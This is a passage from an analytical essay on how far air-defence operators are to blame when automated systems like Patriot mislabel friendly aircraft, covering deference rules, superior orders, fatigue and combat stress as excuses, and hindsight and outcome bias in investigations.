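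Drills and assessments can have the same effect as a written rule requiring deference. If an instructor marks trainees down for spending ten seconds on a query when the system's label was right, and never shows them a wrong label, they will learn that checking lowers their marks.

### What the operator remains free to do

A rule can forbid the operator from overriding the system, allow overrides but discourage them, or require her to check the label independently. These rules have very different effects in the 40-second case.

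| Rule | She queries the track and sees a friendly reply | She consents after 18 seconds without checking |
|---|---|---|
| "Engage every track labelled as a missile" | She has to fire or disobey | She has obeyed |
| "Trust the label unless you are sure it is wrong" | She may refuse, and may have to defend it later | She has done what her superiors prefer |
| "Query every missile label before consenting" | She can refuse with the rule behind her | She has broken the rule |

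Discouragement is the hardest of these to judge, because the manual and daily practice may differ. The operator may have been free to refuse under the manual, but an investigator who asks what happened to the last person who refused may learn that they received a bad assessment. Still, a bad assessment matters much less than a pilot's life, so it is usually reasonable to expect an operator to refuse even when refusal is discouraged. Discouragement does more to explain why refusing never occurred to her.

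A rule that requires operators to check before firing can also be unfair to them. A 20-second window leaves no time for the query, so crews must either break the rule or hold fire and fail to stop the missile. The rule then protects nobody and makes it easy for investigators to blame the crew.

### How the Army came to trust Patriot

In under 20 years, the Army's rules for Patriot went from forbidding the automatic mode to making it the default. Hawley (2017), who began working on the system in the late 1970s, describes this change in *Patriot Wars*.

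Patriot's automatic mode was based on the logic of Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was built to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where a commander would tolerate a lot of risk. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence an engagement. Hawley and his colleagues found the mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance instructing crews not to use the mode.

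During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. Despite stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was delighted with the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automation, but it had no effect. The Army then cut its crews' experience and training. CSET reports that by 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

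Hawley isn't a neutral witness, because he is describing his own advice, which the Army ignored. But the Army's own board of inquiry also criticised the training for its "rote drills", which crews completed to qualify for duty. Hawley thinks this training made the operators brittle in the same way as the software. A specialist on the investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

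### Two shootdowns under two sets of orders

The Patriot system classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence without asking permission. The crew also could not easily ask for advice. Brookings reports that the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The orders therefore allowed a crew to decide quickly and alone to fire, even though it had less information about the airspace than most other crews.

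Afterwards commanders wanted another check before any launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it in the rush.

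The Center for Naval Analyses gives a different account, in which an operator approved the system's recommendation without scrutinising it. CSET also says that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. If an operator approved a recommendation, someone should have checked it first. If Hawley is right, the standby procedure had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and much of the fault lies with whoever introduced the procedure without making sure that the director understood it. Hawley's account seems stronger because he worked on the Army's study of the shootdowns and gives the wording of the order, but the conflict between the accounts is unresolved.

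The Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director because he hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. This argument conflates the Army's standing to reproach the director with whether he deserved reproach. An army that has taught people to trust a system without question has little standing to reproach them for trusting it, but what the director deserved depends on what he could see and do once the missile was in the air.

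### How the Navy ran Aegis

In CSET's comparison, Aegis and Patriot can both identify targets automatically or leave identification to the crew, and both can either flag threats for the crew to engage or engage them unless a person intervenes. But the Navy and the Army organize the work around these systems very differently.

| | Patriot in the Army, up to 2003 | Aegis in the Navy |
|---|---|---|
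| Preferred way to fight | Automatic engagement | A person decides |
| Identifying a track | Crews learn to trust the system | Several sailors take part, even if the system could do it alone |
| Attitude to the equipment | It is reliable | It may be faulty |
| Best-known failure | Crews acted on false missile labels | The Vincennes crew misread or missed correct data |

To illustrate the Navy's attitude, CSET quotes a 1991 training manual, which warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises having other aircraft look at a contact that doesn't reply. But the same passage tells crews to treat the contact as an enemy if they are running out of time and still have no correct reply.

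That instruction settles a doubtful case against the aircraft before anyone has detected it. A crew with broken IFF equipment that followed it would fire at a silent friendly jet. So a navy can prefer people to machines and still leave its people with little to decide. (The Gettysburg's faulty IFF comes to mind, but the manual is 33 years older than that shootdown, and nothing suggests that the crew was using it.)

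The comparison can't show which approach is safer, because the two services faced different threats and a handful of disasters is too few to compare. It is more useful for judging blame. A sailor whose service expects her to question the equipment has more permission to act on her doubts, so she is more to blame if she ignores them.

### The rules since 2003

After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile hits, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. By then the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching trainees to question its labels. But it had not lengthened their training much, and crews in software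 trials still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

A later Army manual that Brookings quotes is more selective about when crews may use automatic mode. Crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, they may use either mode but typically use automatic.

This makes sense as long as the label is right. But the false labels in 2003 were of these two kinds, so the new rule would have put both jets in the automatic category. To protect a friendly jet from a false missile label, a crew needs a check that doesn't depend on the label.

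The Pentagon-wide Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, according to an article on command responsibility in The Cove, an Australian Army website. Lawfare notes that the directive only determines which weapons need an extra review, although many people wrongly believe it bans some. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the current version left key terms ambiguous. The more serious limit for operators is that a weapon can meet the design requirement and still go to a unit whose drills discourage them from using the judgment it allows.

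The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires a revision of the directive by early September and a review every year. The revision was still pending in late July, when Just Security criticised the existing definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, so the January 2023 text remains the one to use for now.

Other documents differ on how much control humans should keep. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The quoted passage concerns the future of targeting in general, so it doesn't change what air-defence crews may do now. *Sen. Kelly amendment in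 defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, though that authority will be of little use to operators who have never practised using it.

### Van den Hoven on the user who cannot check

Even an operator whose orders let her refuse may have no good reason to. The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued in the 1990s that someone who depends on an expert system (a program that reproduces specialist judgment) and can't inspect it also can't justify departing from it. Applied to a weapon crew, the argument goes roughly like this:

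1. The operator has to act on the label or depart from it, and has no time to put off the choice.
2. The system is usually more reliable than her unaided judgment.
3. Departing from the label may let a missile through, so she needs a reason to think the label is wrong this time.
4. She can't inspect how the system reached the label, so she has no such reason.
5. She therefore can't justify departing from it.

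If the argument works, the decision to have somebody work under those conditions needs defending, and it is a mistake to look for the operator's fault in her later consent. Part of that decision may be hers, if she took the post knowing what it involved.

The fourth step is the weak one. An operator who can't inspect the system's reasoning may still be able to see that its conclusion is wrong. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of adding up a long list of numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, you know there is a mistake without redoing the sum. Another total could be wrong by thousands, and you wouldn't notice unless you went through every step. Similarly, an operator who sees a friendly IFF reply on a track labelled as a missile can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about the software.

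A defender of van den Hoven could answer that the system may already have processed the reply and given it little weight, perhaps because the enemy has learned to fake one. If the operator's instructors told her this, the reply gives her less reason to refuse. If nobody did, it seems far-fetched to say she should have assumed it.

The argument is strong when the operator has only 20 seconds, because she can't get the reply in time, but weak when she has 40 seconds, which is long enough. It is also strong whenever the display hides every sign of a mistake, although someone is responsible for choosing that display.

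### Why deferring can be right

Raz also offers the best-known defence of obeying an authority you disagree with. He thinks an authority is normally legitimate if you would act better by following its directives than by following your own judgment. Air-defence headquarters often meets this standard, since it may have data from ships and radar planes that a single battery lacks. Pilots also plan their routes home on the assumption that batteries will follow the published rules, so an operator who improvises can disrupt those plans even if her judgment is good.

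Deferring to the system itself can also save lives. Hawley warns that operators who trust the system too little may interfere with it in a saturation attack. A rough calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose, as before, that a missile kills 20 people if it gets through, an interceptor stops 80% of missiles, and a friendly jet has a crew of two. Suppose also that operators who are free to override the system refuse to fire at 60% of the jets it has mislabelled as missiles, but also at 5% of real missiles.

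| Out of 1,000 missile labels | Lives saved by overrides | Lives lost through overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 950 missiles and 50 friendly jets | 60 | 760 |
| 100 missiles and 900 friendly jets | 1,080 | 80 |

All these numbers are invented. In the first row, a ban on overrides would harm 30 jets but still save 700 lives on balance. In the second, it would cause a net loss of 1,000 lives. In 2003 the Army used a rule designed for conditions like those in the first row in a war that looked more like the second.

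The case for deference has limits because an authority's advantage depends on circumstances, and the people who write a rule can't know what will be in the sky a year later. A crew that has seen only friendly aircraft for a week knows something the rule's writers didn't. The rule may still deserve obedience, but the crew has good reason to report that it no longer fits.

### Superior orders

Soldiers can't excuse everything by pointing to an order. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows superior orders as a defence only if three things are all true:

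- The person had a legal obligation to obey the order.
- The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so the defence applies mainly to war crimes.

A crew that shoots down the wrong aircraft by mistake will rarely need the defense in Article 33. The obvious charge would be intentionally attacking civilians, and a crew that believes it is stopping a missile doesn't intend that. The United States also hasn't joined the International Criminal Court. Article 33 is more useful here as a careful statement of when obeying orders excuses someone.

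An order is manifestly unlawful if an ordinary soldier could see that it is unlawful without asking a lawyer. The best-known description comes from an Israeli military court, which said that a black flag flies over such an order. The case arose after border police shot dead dozens of Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956 for breaking a curfew the villagers hadn't heard about. An instruction to follow the system's labels looks nothing like such an order. It names no victim, it is meant to protect people, and much of the time it is good advice. The instruction may still be terrible, for instance because its author ignored the ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles, but an operator can't see that from her console.

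An order that forbids operators to act on evidence is different. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who carry out an attack must call it off if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. A commander might order crews never to abort a missile in flight, whatever they learn. An operator who then sees that the target is an airliner doesn't need legal training to know that obeying would breach the duty to call off the attack. An order to fire at every silent track beside a busy civilian airport could be manifestly unlawful from the start.

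The order "Fire at every missile label" falls between these. It can be lawful as a general rule, but applying it to a track that the operator knows is an airliner would be monstrous. Its author presumably never meant it to cover that case, so an operator who holds fire is hardly disobeying.

The law is less useful in the 40-second case, since the rules on attacking civilians don't protect a friendly military pilot. But the moral version of the test still applies, because no competent officer who tells crews to "trust the label" wants them to shoot down a colleague whose IFF reply is on the screen.

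### When obeying moves the blame

When an operator follows a rule, blame moves to the people who wrote it if the rule, or the training that went with it, kept her from finding the mistake. If her orders forbade the query, or if her superiors set a 20-second window and told her to fire on the label, she did what a conscientious person in her position would probably have done. Her superiors had months to ask how often the label would be wrong. Blame also moves, at least in part, from an operator whose drills never included a false label to the people who trained her.

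ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for certifying military AI before purchase, describes the risks of brittle and opaque systems as "upstream design problems, not operator problems". That is often fair to operators, but it places too little blame on doctrine. The report also says that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. They weren't fixed for Patriot. The Army told crews to avoid the automatic mode, later made it the default, and restricted it again after the shootdowns. Officers could have made each of these decisions differently without waiting for a new weapon.

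The people who write a rule may also have excuses. In 2003 it was reasonable to expect heavy missile attacks on Iraq's neighbours, and a default suited to those attacks was defensible on the first day. It became harder to defend as the friendly sorties mounted and few missiles came, and the people who received the daily counts should have acted.

An operator who had clear evidence against the system's label and permission to act on it is still to blame if she followed an order to defer, because the order did not force her to fire. Suppose she saw a friendly reply with 12 seconds left but consented because refusing would have meant an awkward conversation with her commander. She let a colleague die to avoid embarrassment, and the commander who made refusal awkward is also to blame.

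The hardest case is an operator who has been ordered never to override the system and sees a reply identifying the target as friendly. She must either disobey, perhaps at the risk of a court martial, or kill someone she knows is on her own side. The threat of punishment mitigates her blame, and it would be harsh to treat her like someone who fired carelessly. But she can't claim ignorance, and the three seconds it takes to read "friendly" are enough to see that the order was never meant to make her fire on her own side.

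## Fear, fatigue and combat stress as excuses

An operator may have working equipment, time for the IFF query and orders that allow her to refuse, and still approve the shot because she is terrified or has hardly slept. It is easy to sympathise with her, but whether she has an excuse depends on how fear or exhaustion affected her control, knowledge or alternatives during those 40 seconds.

### How each impairment could weaken a condition for blame

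Fear mainly affects whether an operator meets the knowledge condition. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that strong emotion narrows attention, so that people concentrate on whatever seems most urgent and miss the rest. An operator who thinks a missile is about to hit her ship may watch its distance shrink and never notice the friendly IFF reply beside it. Blaming her would be easier to justify if she had missed the reply on a quiet night.

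Fatigue slows people down, which can take away a reasonable alternative. Suppose an exhausted operator needs twice as long as usual to read the alert and decide, while the IFF query still takes ten seconds. Reading, querying and deciding take 20 + 10 + 16 = 46 seconds, six more than she has. She can read and decide in 36 seconds if she skips the query, so she is in much the same position as a rested operator with a 20-second window. If she is only 50% slower than usual, all three steps take 37 seconds and she still has time for the query.

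Fatigue may also make it harder to stop a response that has already started, which even rested people struggle to do when nearly every target is a foe.

Weeks of attacks can make an operator more likely to see an ambiguous track as hostile, and sometimes this is sound reasoning rather than impairment. Suppose a missile is three times as likely as a friendly jet to show a particular speed and course. If 2% of tracks are missiles and the rest are friendly jets, a track with that speed and course has about a 6% chance of being a missile. During a barrage in which half the tracks are missiles, the chance is 75%. The threshold given earlier for firing at what might be a two-person jet was about 11%, so an operator could sensibly hold fire one week and shoot at an identical track the next.

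An operator's judgment is impaired if she still expects a barrage after the attacks have stopped, or if her expectations distort what she thinks she sees. The inquiry into the USS Vincennes shootdown suspected that something like the second problem led the crew to report a climbing airliner as descending. An operator can update her expectations if someone tells her how the situation has changed, but she can hardly correct a distortion she isn't aware of.

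### Sleep loss in experiments

*The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, includes several small experiments that bear on weapon crews.

| Participants | Sleep | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 active-duty soldiers | Two nights with a chance to sleep for 2 hours | Telling friends from foes in a demanding shooting task | More errors after each night; accuracy in hitting foes no worse |
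| 16 conscripts | 2.1 hours, compared with 8.0 | Handling several tasks at once | Lower scores |
| 24 entrants to naval aviation training | Four nights with a chance to sleep for 4 hours | Working memory | Higher scores |
| 12 oil-refinery operators | 3.7 hours, compared with 7.1 | Running a simulated distillation process on a busy day | No significant difference in time without production |

The soldiers' task, from a 2019 study by Smith and colleagues, most resembles identifying a track. They could still shoot accurately but got worse at deciding whom to shoot. Head and colleagues found the same pattern in infantrymen who were mentally tired from a tedious task. The refinery operators' job most resembles control-room work, and losing about half their sleep did them no measurable harm, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate effect. The aviation entrants probably improved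 because they had practised the test.

Other results are mixed too. *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance* did not confirm the expected effect of sleep deprivation on performance. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* describes an anonymous survey of 679 US soldiers in Afghanistan in which those who slept too little had more accidents and made more mistakes. Soldiers in heavy fighting probably sleep less and also have more chances to make mistakes, so a survey can't show how much of the difference was due to sleep.

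Olsen and colleagues studied moral reasoning in military cadets who slept two and a half hours a night for five days. According to *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, which compares its own results with theirs, the tired cadets gave less weight to moral principles and more to maintaining existing norms. Scores dropped the most among cadets who had scored highest on principled reasoning when rested. Some of that drop may be a statistical artefact, since people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average next time. Night workers showed the same pattern much more weakly, and their schedule is probably closer to an ordinary ship's watch than the cadets' was.

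These findings do little to excuse an operator who mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, because she doesn't need principled moral reasoning to know that killing a colleague is wrong. They may help excuse an operator who has orders never to override the system and then sees a reply identifying the target as friendly, because exhaustion could make her stick to the order.

Slow moral judgment can matter as much as bad judgment, because in veto mode the pilot still dies if the operator makes the right decision too late. *Battlefield ethics training* cites an experiment by Killgore and colleagues in which sleep-deprived people took longer over moral decisions but didn't make worse ones.

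The evidence for excusing a tired operator is much stronger if she has slept two hours than if she has slept five. An investigator should therefore find out how long she had slept, how long she had been awake, and how she performed in drills when equally tired.

### Doris and Murphy on soldiers in combat

In 2007 Doris and his fellow philosopher Dominic Murphy argued that soldiers who commit atrocities often deserve a full excuse. They assume that blame requires normative competence. In a lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale summarised their definition of normative competence as the capacity to appreciate ethical considerations, find out the relevant facts and work out how to act on the resulting judgment. Doris and Murphy argue that war damages this capacity so badly that we should presume soldiers have an excuse.

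In *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, Brink describes the pressures that Doris and Murphy think can excuse soldiers' wrongdoing. Soldiers on the battlefield face noise, filth, exhaustion, lack of sleep, grief for dead comrades and the feeling that responsibility is spread across the group. Training has already made them less reluctant to use violence, less independent in their judgment and more inclined to see the enemy as less than human. Doris and Murphy extend the excuse to the American guards who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, away from any battle.

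Brink agrees that "hot combat" can excuse a soldier fully or partly, and adds that soldiers in it often have to decide in an instant. He sees much less reason to excuse crimes committed outside immediate combat, and almost none to excuse those committed in a prison. Doris and Murphy would let military tribunals punish soldiers despite a full excuse. Brink finds this extraordinary because someone with a full excuse doesn't deserve punishment.

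An air-defence crew under missile attack is in hot combat even though its control room is clean and far from the enemy. A crew that gets one false alert on a quiet watch shares only the lack of time with soldiers in a firefight, and the operator in the 40-second case has enough time to check.

Brink mainly objects that Doris and Murphy confuse performance with competence. A golfer who misses an easy putt may still have been able to make it. Likewise, many soldiers behave badly under pressure, but that doesn't show they couldn't have behaved well. We need evidence of what the person could do, and Brink thinks the soldier seeking an excuse should have to provide it.

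The sleep experiments come closer to providing this evidence than surveys of bad behaviour do. Brink says people who have a capacity succeed regularly in similar circumstances. If a soldier reliably tells friends from foes when rested but often fails after two hours' sleep, her capacity has shrunk. She still identifies some targets correctly, so the capacity hasn't disappeared, which points to a partial excuse.

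### Talbert and Wolfendale's reply

In their 2019 book *War Crimes*, Talbert and Wolfendale argue that situational pressure often does not excuse soldiers from blame. In her Oxford lecture, Wolfendale pointed out that some people who take part in an atrocity enjoy it while others in the same atrocity feel disgust, which is hard to explain if the situation determines how people behave. She and Talbert think that soldiers interpret their training and circumstances according to their own beliefs and values, so their acts still reflect something about them.

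For Talbert and Wolfendale, blame depends on the attitude towards the victim that an act expresses, even if the person couldn't help acquiring that attitude. A torturer who believes that his victim deserves to suffer is ignorant of a moral truth, but this doesn't excuse him, because he knows he is hurting someone and doesn't care as he should. By contrast, someone who unknowingly serves a friend poisonous food is ignorant of the circumstances, and the act doesn't express a bad attitude towards the friend.

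Woodside, reviewing *War Crimes*, finds some of this reasoning circular. When critics suggest that military culture may have shaped the soldiers' values too, Talbert and Wolfendale answer that this ignores the soldiers' agency. But the dispute is about whether the soldiers had enough agency to be blameworthy. The objection seems fair. It means that the idea that blame depends on attitudes needs its own defence, though it doesn't refute the idea.

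### From atrocities to identification errors

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to an operator who misidentifies a track, because she doesn't know what she is shooting at. Her ignorance is like that of the person who serves the poisoned food. Talbert and Wolfendale can therefore excuse her on their theory without deciding how much stress a person can take. Wolfendale also accepts that extreme fear and fatigue may seriously undermine basic thinking. Brink says we should be prepared to excuse soldiers in combat who have trouble telling combatants from noncombatants.

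Talbert and Wolfendale also object that excusing war criminals would make it unreasonable for victims to blame their attackers. *When Soldiers Are Victims, but Real Victims Are Forgotten* criticizes Doris and Murphy on similar grounds. The objection is powerful when soldiers have murdered villagers but weaker after a shootdown, because telling a dead pilot's family that an exhausted operator mistook his aircraft for a missile doesn't require them to accept that his life didn't matter.

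The operator can still be at fault if her ignorance shows a lack of concern. If she was rested and skipped the IFF query because she couldn't be bothered, she cared too little about who might be in the aircraft. Forgetting the query after 30 hours awake is much weaker evidence that she didn't care. Fatigue can therefore weaken the case for blame even when we can't show that it made the query impossible.

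### Full excuse, partial excuse and mitigation

A person with a full excuse isn't to blame at all for what they did. A person with a partial excuse is less to blame than someone unimpaired who did the same thing, and in some legal systems a partial excuse reduces the offence. Mitigation doesn't change the verdict but is a reason for a milder response, such as a shorter sentence. Brink also suggests that an army could censure a soldier without imposing a penalty.

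An operator who collapses from exhaustion while the veto window runs out has a full excuse for missing it. One who needs twice as long as usual to decide has a partial excuse. That excuse becomes full if she had no time for a check and firing was reasonable given the stakes. An operator who is merely tired after an ordinary watch, and who had time to send the query and habitually sends it, can at most have her blame reduced.

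An impairment excuses a mistake only if it helps explain it. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. With his authorisation, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, writes that every input he had "pointed in the same direction". He must have been exhausted, but a rested leader with the same reports might well have given the same order, so the reports are a better excuse for him than his exhaustion.

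### Two legal tests for an impaired mind

Criminal law generally makes it hard to excuse people because of their mental state. Article 31 of the Rome Statute makes mental incapacity a complete defence, while diminished responsibility in England and Wales is a partial defence to murder.

| | Article 31, on mental incapacity | Diminished responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must have | A mental disease or defect | An abnormality of mental functioning from a recognised medical condition |
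| How badly it must affect them | It destroys the relevant capacity | It substantially impairs the relevant ability |
| Which capacities count | Appreciating the nature or unlawfulness of the conduct, or controlling it to comply with the law | Understanding the conduct, forming a rational judgment or exercising self-control |
| Result | No criminal responsibility | Manslaughter instead of murder |

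Ordinary fear or tiredness meets neither test. A soldier whose mental capacity was substantially diminished but not destroyed can still ask the International Criminal Court for a lighter sentence, because the court's rules treat this as a mitigating circumstance.

Alexander Blackman, a Royal Marines sergeant, commanded a small post in Helmand, Afghanistan. On 15 September 2011 his patrol found an insurgent whom a helicopter had badly wounded. Blackman had him moved out of view of a surveillance camera, waited until the helicopter had gone, and shot him in the chest. He then told his men that he had just broken the Geneva Convention.

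A court martial convicted him of murder in 2013 and sentenced him to life with a minimum term of ten years. On appeal in 2014, the minimum fell to eight years, largely because of psychiatric evidence about combat stress. The Court Martial Appeal Court's *R v Blackman* (2017) then replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter by reason of diminished responsibility, after three psychiatrists agreed that he had been suffering from an adjustment disorder, a recognised reaction to stress. His mental state had started as mitigation and become a partial excuse. (The court later replaced the life sentence with seven years in prison.)

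The judges didn't think combat stress was enough by itself. They relied on the disorder in combination with "quite exceptional stressors". Blackman's father had recently died. Insurgents had thrown grenades at Blackman and killed his junior officer. He was short of sleep, and his men patrolled for five to ten hours a day in extreme heat. He had been an exemplary soldier before the deployment. The judges concluded that the disorder and these stressors had substantially impaired his ability to form a rational judgment and to control himself.

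His case differs from an engagement error in almost everything that matters for blame, because he knew the man was alive, helpless and protected by law, and killed him anyway. The defence of diminished responsibility presupposes an intention to kill or seriously injure. An operator who thinks she is stopping a missile has no such intention, so she wouldn't need the defence. If she faced a charge based on carelessness, the court would have to consider whether her conduct fell far enough below what it could expect of an operator in her position.

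Blackman's disorder also affected his judgment about whether to keep to the armed forces' standards. A frightened operator may accept all those standards and still misread a screen. It would be odd to give her less sympathy than Blackman because she has no diagnosis.

One part of the court's reasoning does apply to weapon crews. Blackman sounded calm on video and planned the killing with some care, but the psychiatrists said that someone with his disorder could seem rational while planning and acting. An investigator shouldn't assume that an operator was thinking clearly just because her voice was steady on the control-room recording.

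### Crews selected and trained for stress

Armed forces choose crews for their ability to cope with fear and exhaustion, then train them to do it. We can therefore reasonably expect more of them. An operator who has practised sending the IFF query after a sleepless night has a weaker excuse for forgetting it than a civilian would.

But training doesn't make anyone immune to stress or fatigue. In Blackman's case, the Court Martial Appeal Court accepted that elite troops train to withstand stress but that everyone still has a breaking point. The defence psychiatrist Neil Greenberg testified that 20–25% of combat troops sent to Iraq and Afghanistan had a mental health difficulty at some point. Serving soldiers also made more friend-or-foe errors after two hours' sleep.

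Frightening drills teach an operator to act quickly under pressure, but if she has always done them well rested, her certificate isn't evidence that she can question a label while exhausted.

### Who set the watch schedule

Operators rarely choose their own hours. If a commander keeps a crew on watch for 18 hours when a relief crew is available, the commander deserves much of the blame for a missed check. An operator who had eight hours off and chose to play cards instead of sleeping is more to blame for her tiredness.

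An exhausted operator can sometimes ask for relief, and if her commander refuses, she has done what she could. If she says nothing, she may be partly at fault, but people are not always good judges of their own condition. The psychiatrists thought Blackman wouldn't have connected his poor sleep and irritability with a psychological problem. Crews need somebody else to watch for the signs, and his post had no trained colleague to do that until three days before the killing.

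The commander may have an excuse too. Blackman had 16 marines to do work previously done by 25, so he sometimes had to send them out both morning and evening. His superiors disagreed about how well they had supported him. The court didn't settle this, because only his own perception of their support affected his state of mind. Anyone who wanted to blame those superiors would have to settle it and find out whether they had any marines to spare. If they had none, the fault may lie with whoever decided how many people to send.

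A commander with no relief crew may still be able to choose the firing mode. If the commander leaves an exhausted crew in veto mode when friendly aircraft are nearby and an attack is unlikely, the commander has little basis for blaming the operator for vetoing three seconds late.

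## Judging the decision after the outcome is known

Suppose 100 operators each see an unidentified track, send the IFF query, get no reply and consent to fire. On the earlier figures for working equipment, a silent track has a 98% chance of being a missile, so about two of these operators shoot down a friendly jet. All 100 made the same decision for the same reasons, but only those two are likely to face an inquiry, and the investigators will already know that the track was a jet.

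Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. An investigator with this bias thinks the operator should have realised that the silent track might well be friendly. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it ended badly, and it can affect even an investigator who accepts that the chance of a missile was 98%.

### The founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes how he gave people short scenarios and asked how likely various outcomes were. He told some of them what had happened and asked what people who didn't know would say. They gave the actual outcome a higher probability than people who really didn't know did.

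Attempts to repeat this experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them from 2025. Researchers have also found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on this experiment alone.

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities. Twenty students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that killed 8% of patients but would relieve the man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher. Each student saw both versions of a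 case, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count still showed a gap of 0.64, although that estimate is rough. An investigator's sincere promise to ignore the outcome is therefore little protection against this bias.

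Baron and Hershey suggest that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision. One such argument is that the person should have gathered more information, but that is equally true when the outcome is good. An operator who skips the IFF query and destroys a real missile makes the same mistake as one who skips it and kills a colleague, though hardly anyone will investigate the first operator.

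### Soldiers and students judging an air strike

*Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) tested whether outcomes affect judgments about military decisions by presenting participants with three hypothetical attacks. One was based on a 2009 air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan, according to *How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019). Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a river bank, and local people came to siphon off the fuel. An American jet bombed the trucks at the request of German forces, killing up to 142 people, most of them civilians. German prosecutors cleared the officers who had called in the strike, on the grounds that they hadn't known the civilians were there.

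In each scenario, the facts before the attack were identical, but some participants learned that civilians had died and others that none had. The participants were students in Israel with combat experience, students in Israel without it, students in Melbourne, and officers of the Australian Defence Force. All four groups showed outcome bias, and most participants were at least somewhat more inclined to call the attack unlawful if civilians had died. The bias was weakest among the Israeli students with combat experience and comparatively weak among the Australian officers.

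The comparison between the two Israeli groups is the most informative, because the Australian officers differed from the students in age, country and profession as well as experience. But students who have been in combat may also differ from other students in ways unrelated to what they learned there. Broude and Levy conclude only that people with operational experience "may be less prone" to the bias than legal experts.

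An assessor can also judge badly without showing outcome bias, for example by clearing every officer whatever happened. Former operators may be good at ignoring the outcome but too lenient towards people who remind them of themselves. It would make sense for a panel to include them, but not to consist only of them.

Inbar Levy told Furze that overconfidence can be just as strong as outcome bias in experienced decision-makers. She also mentioned research showing that people take fewer risks when they expect others to judge them in hindsight. In air defence, it isn't clear whether that caution would favour firing or holding fire. An operator who fears an inquiry into a friendly shootdown may hold fire and let a real missile through.

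### Remedies

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants on how outcomes affect blame and how to reduce the effect. In the first, 169 Americans read about a strawberry farmer who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes it won't flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river doesn't flood, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

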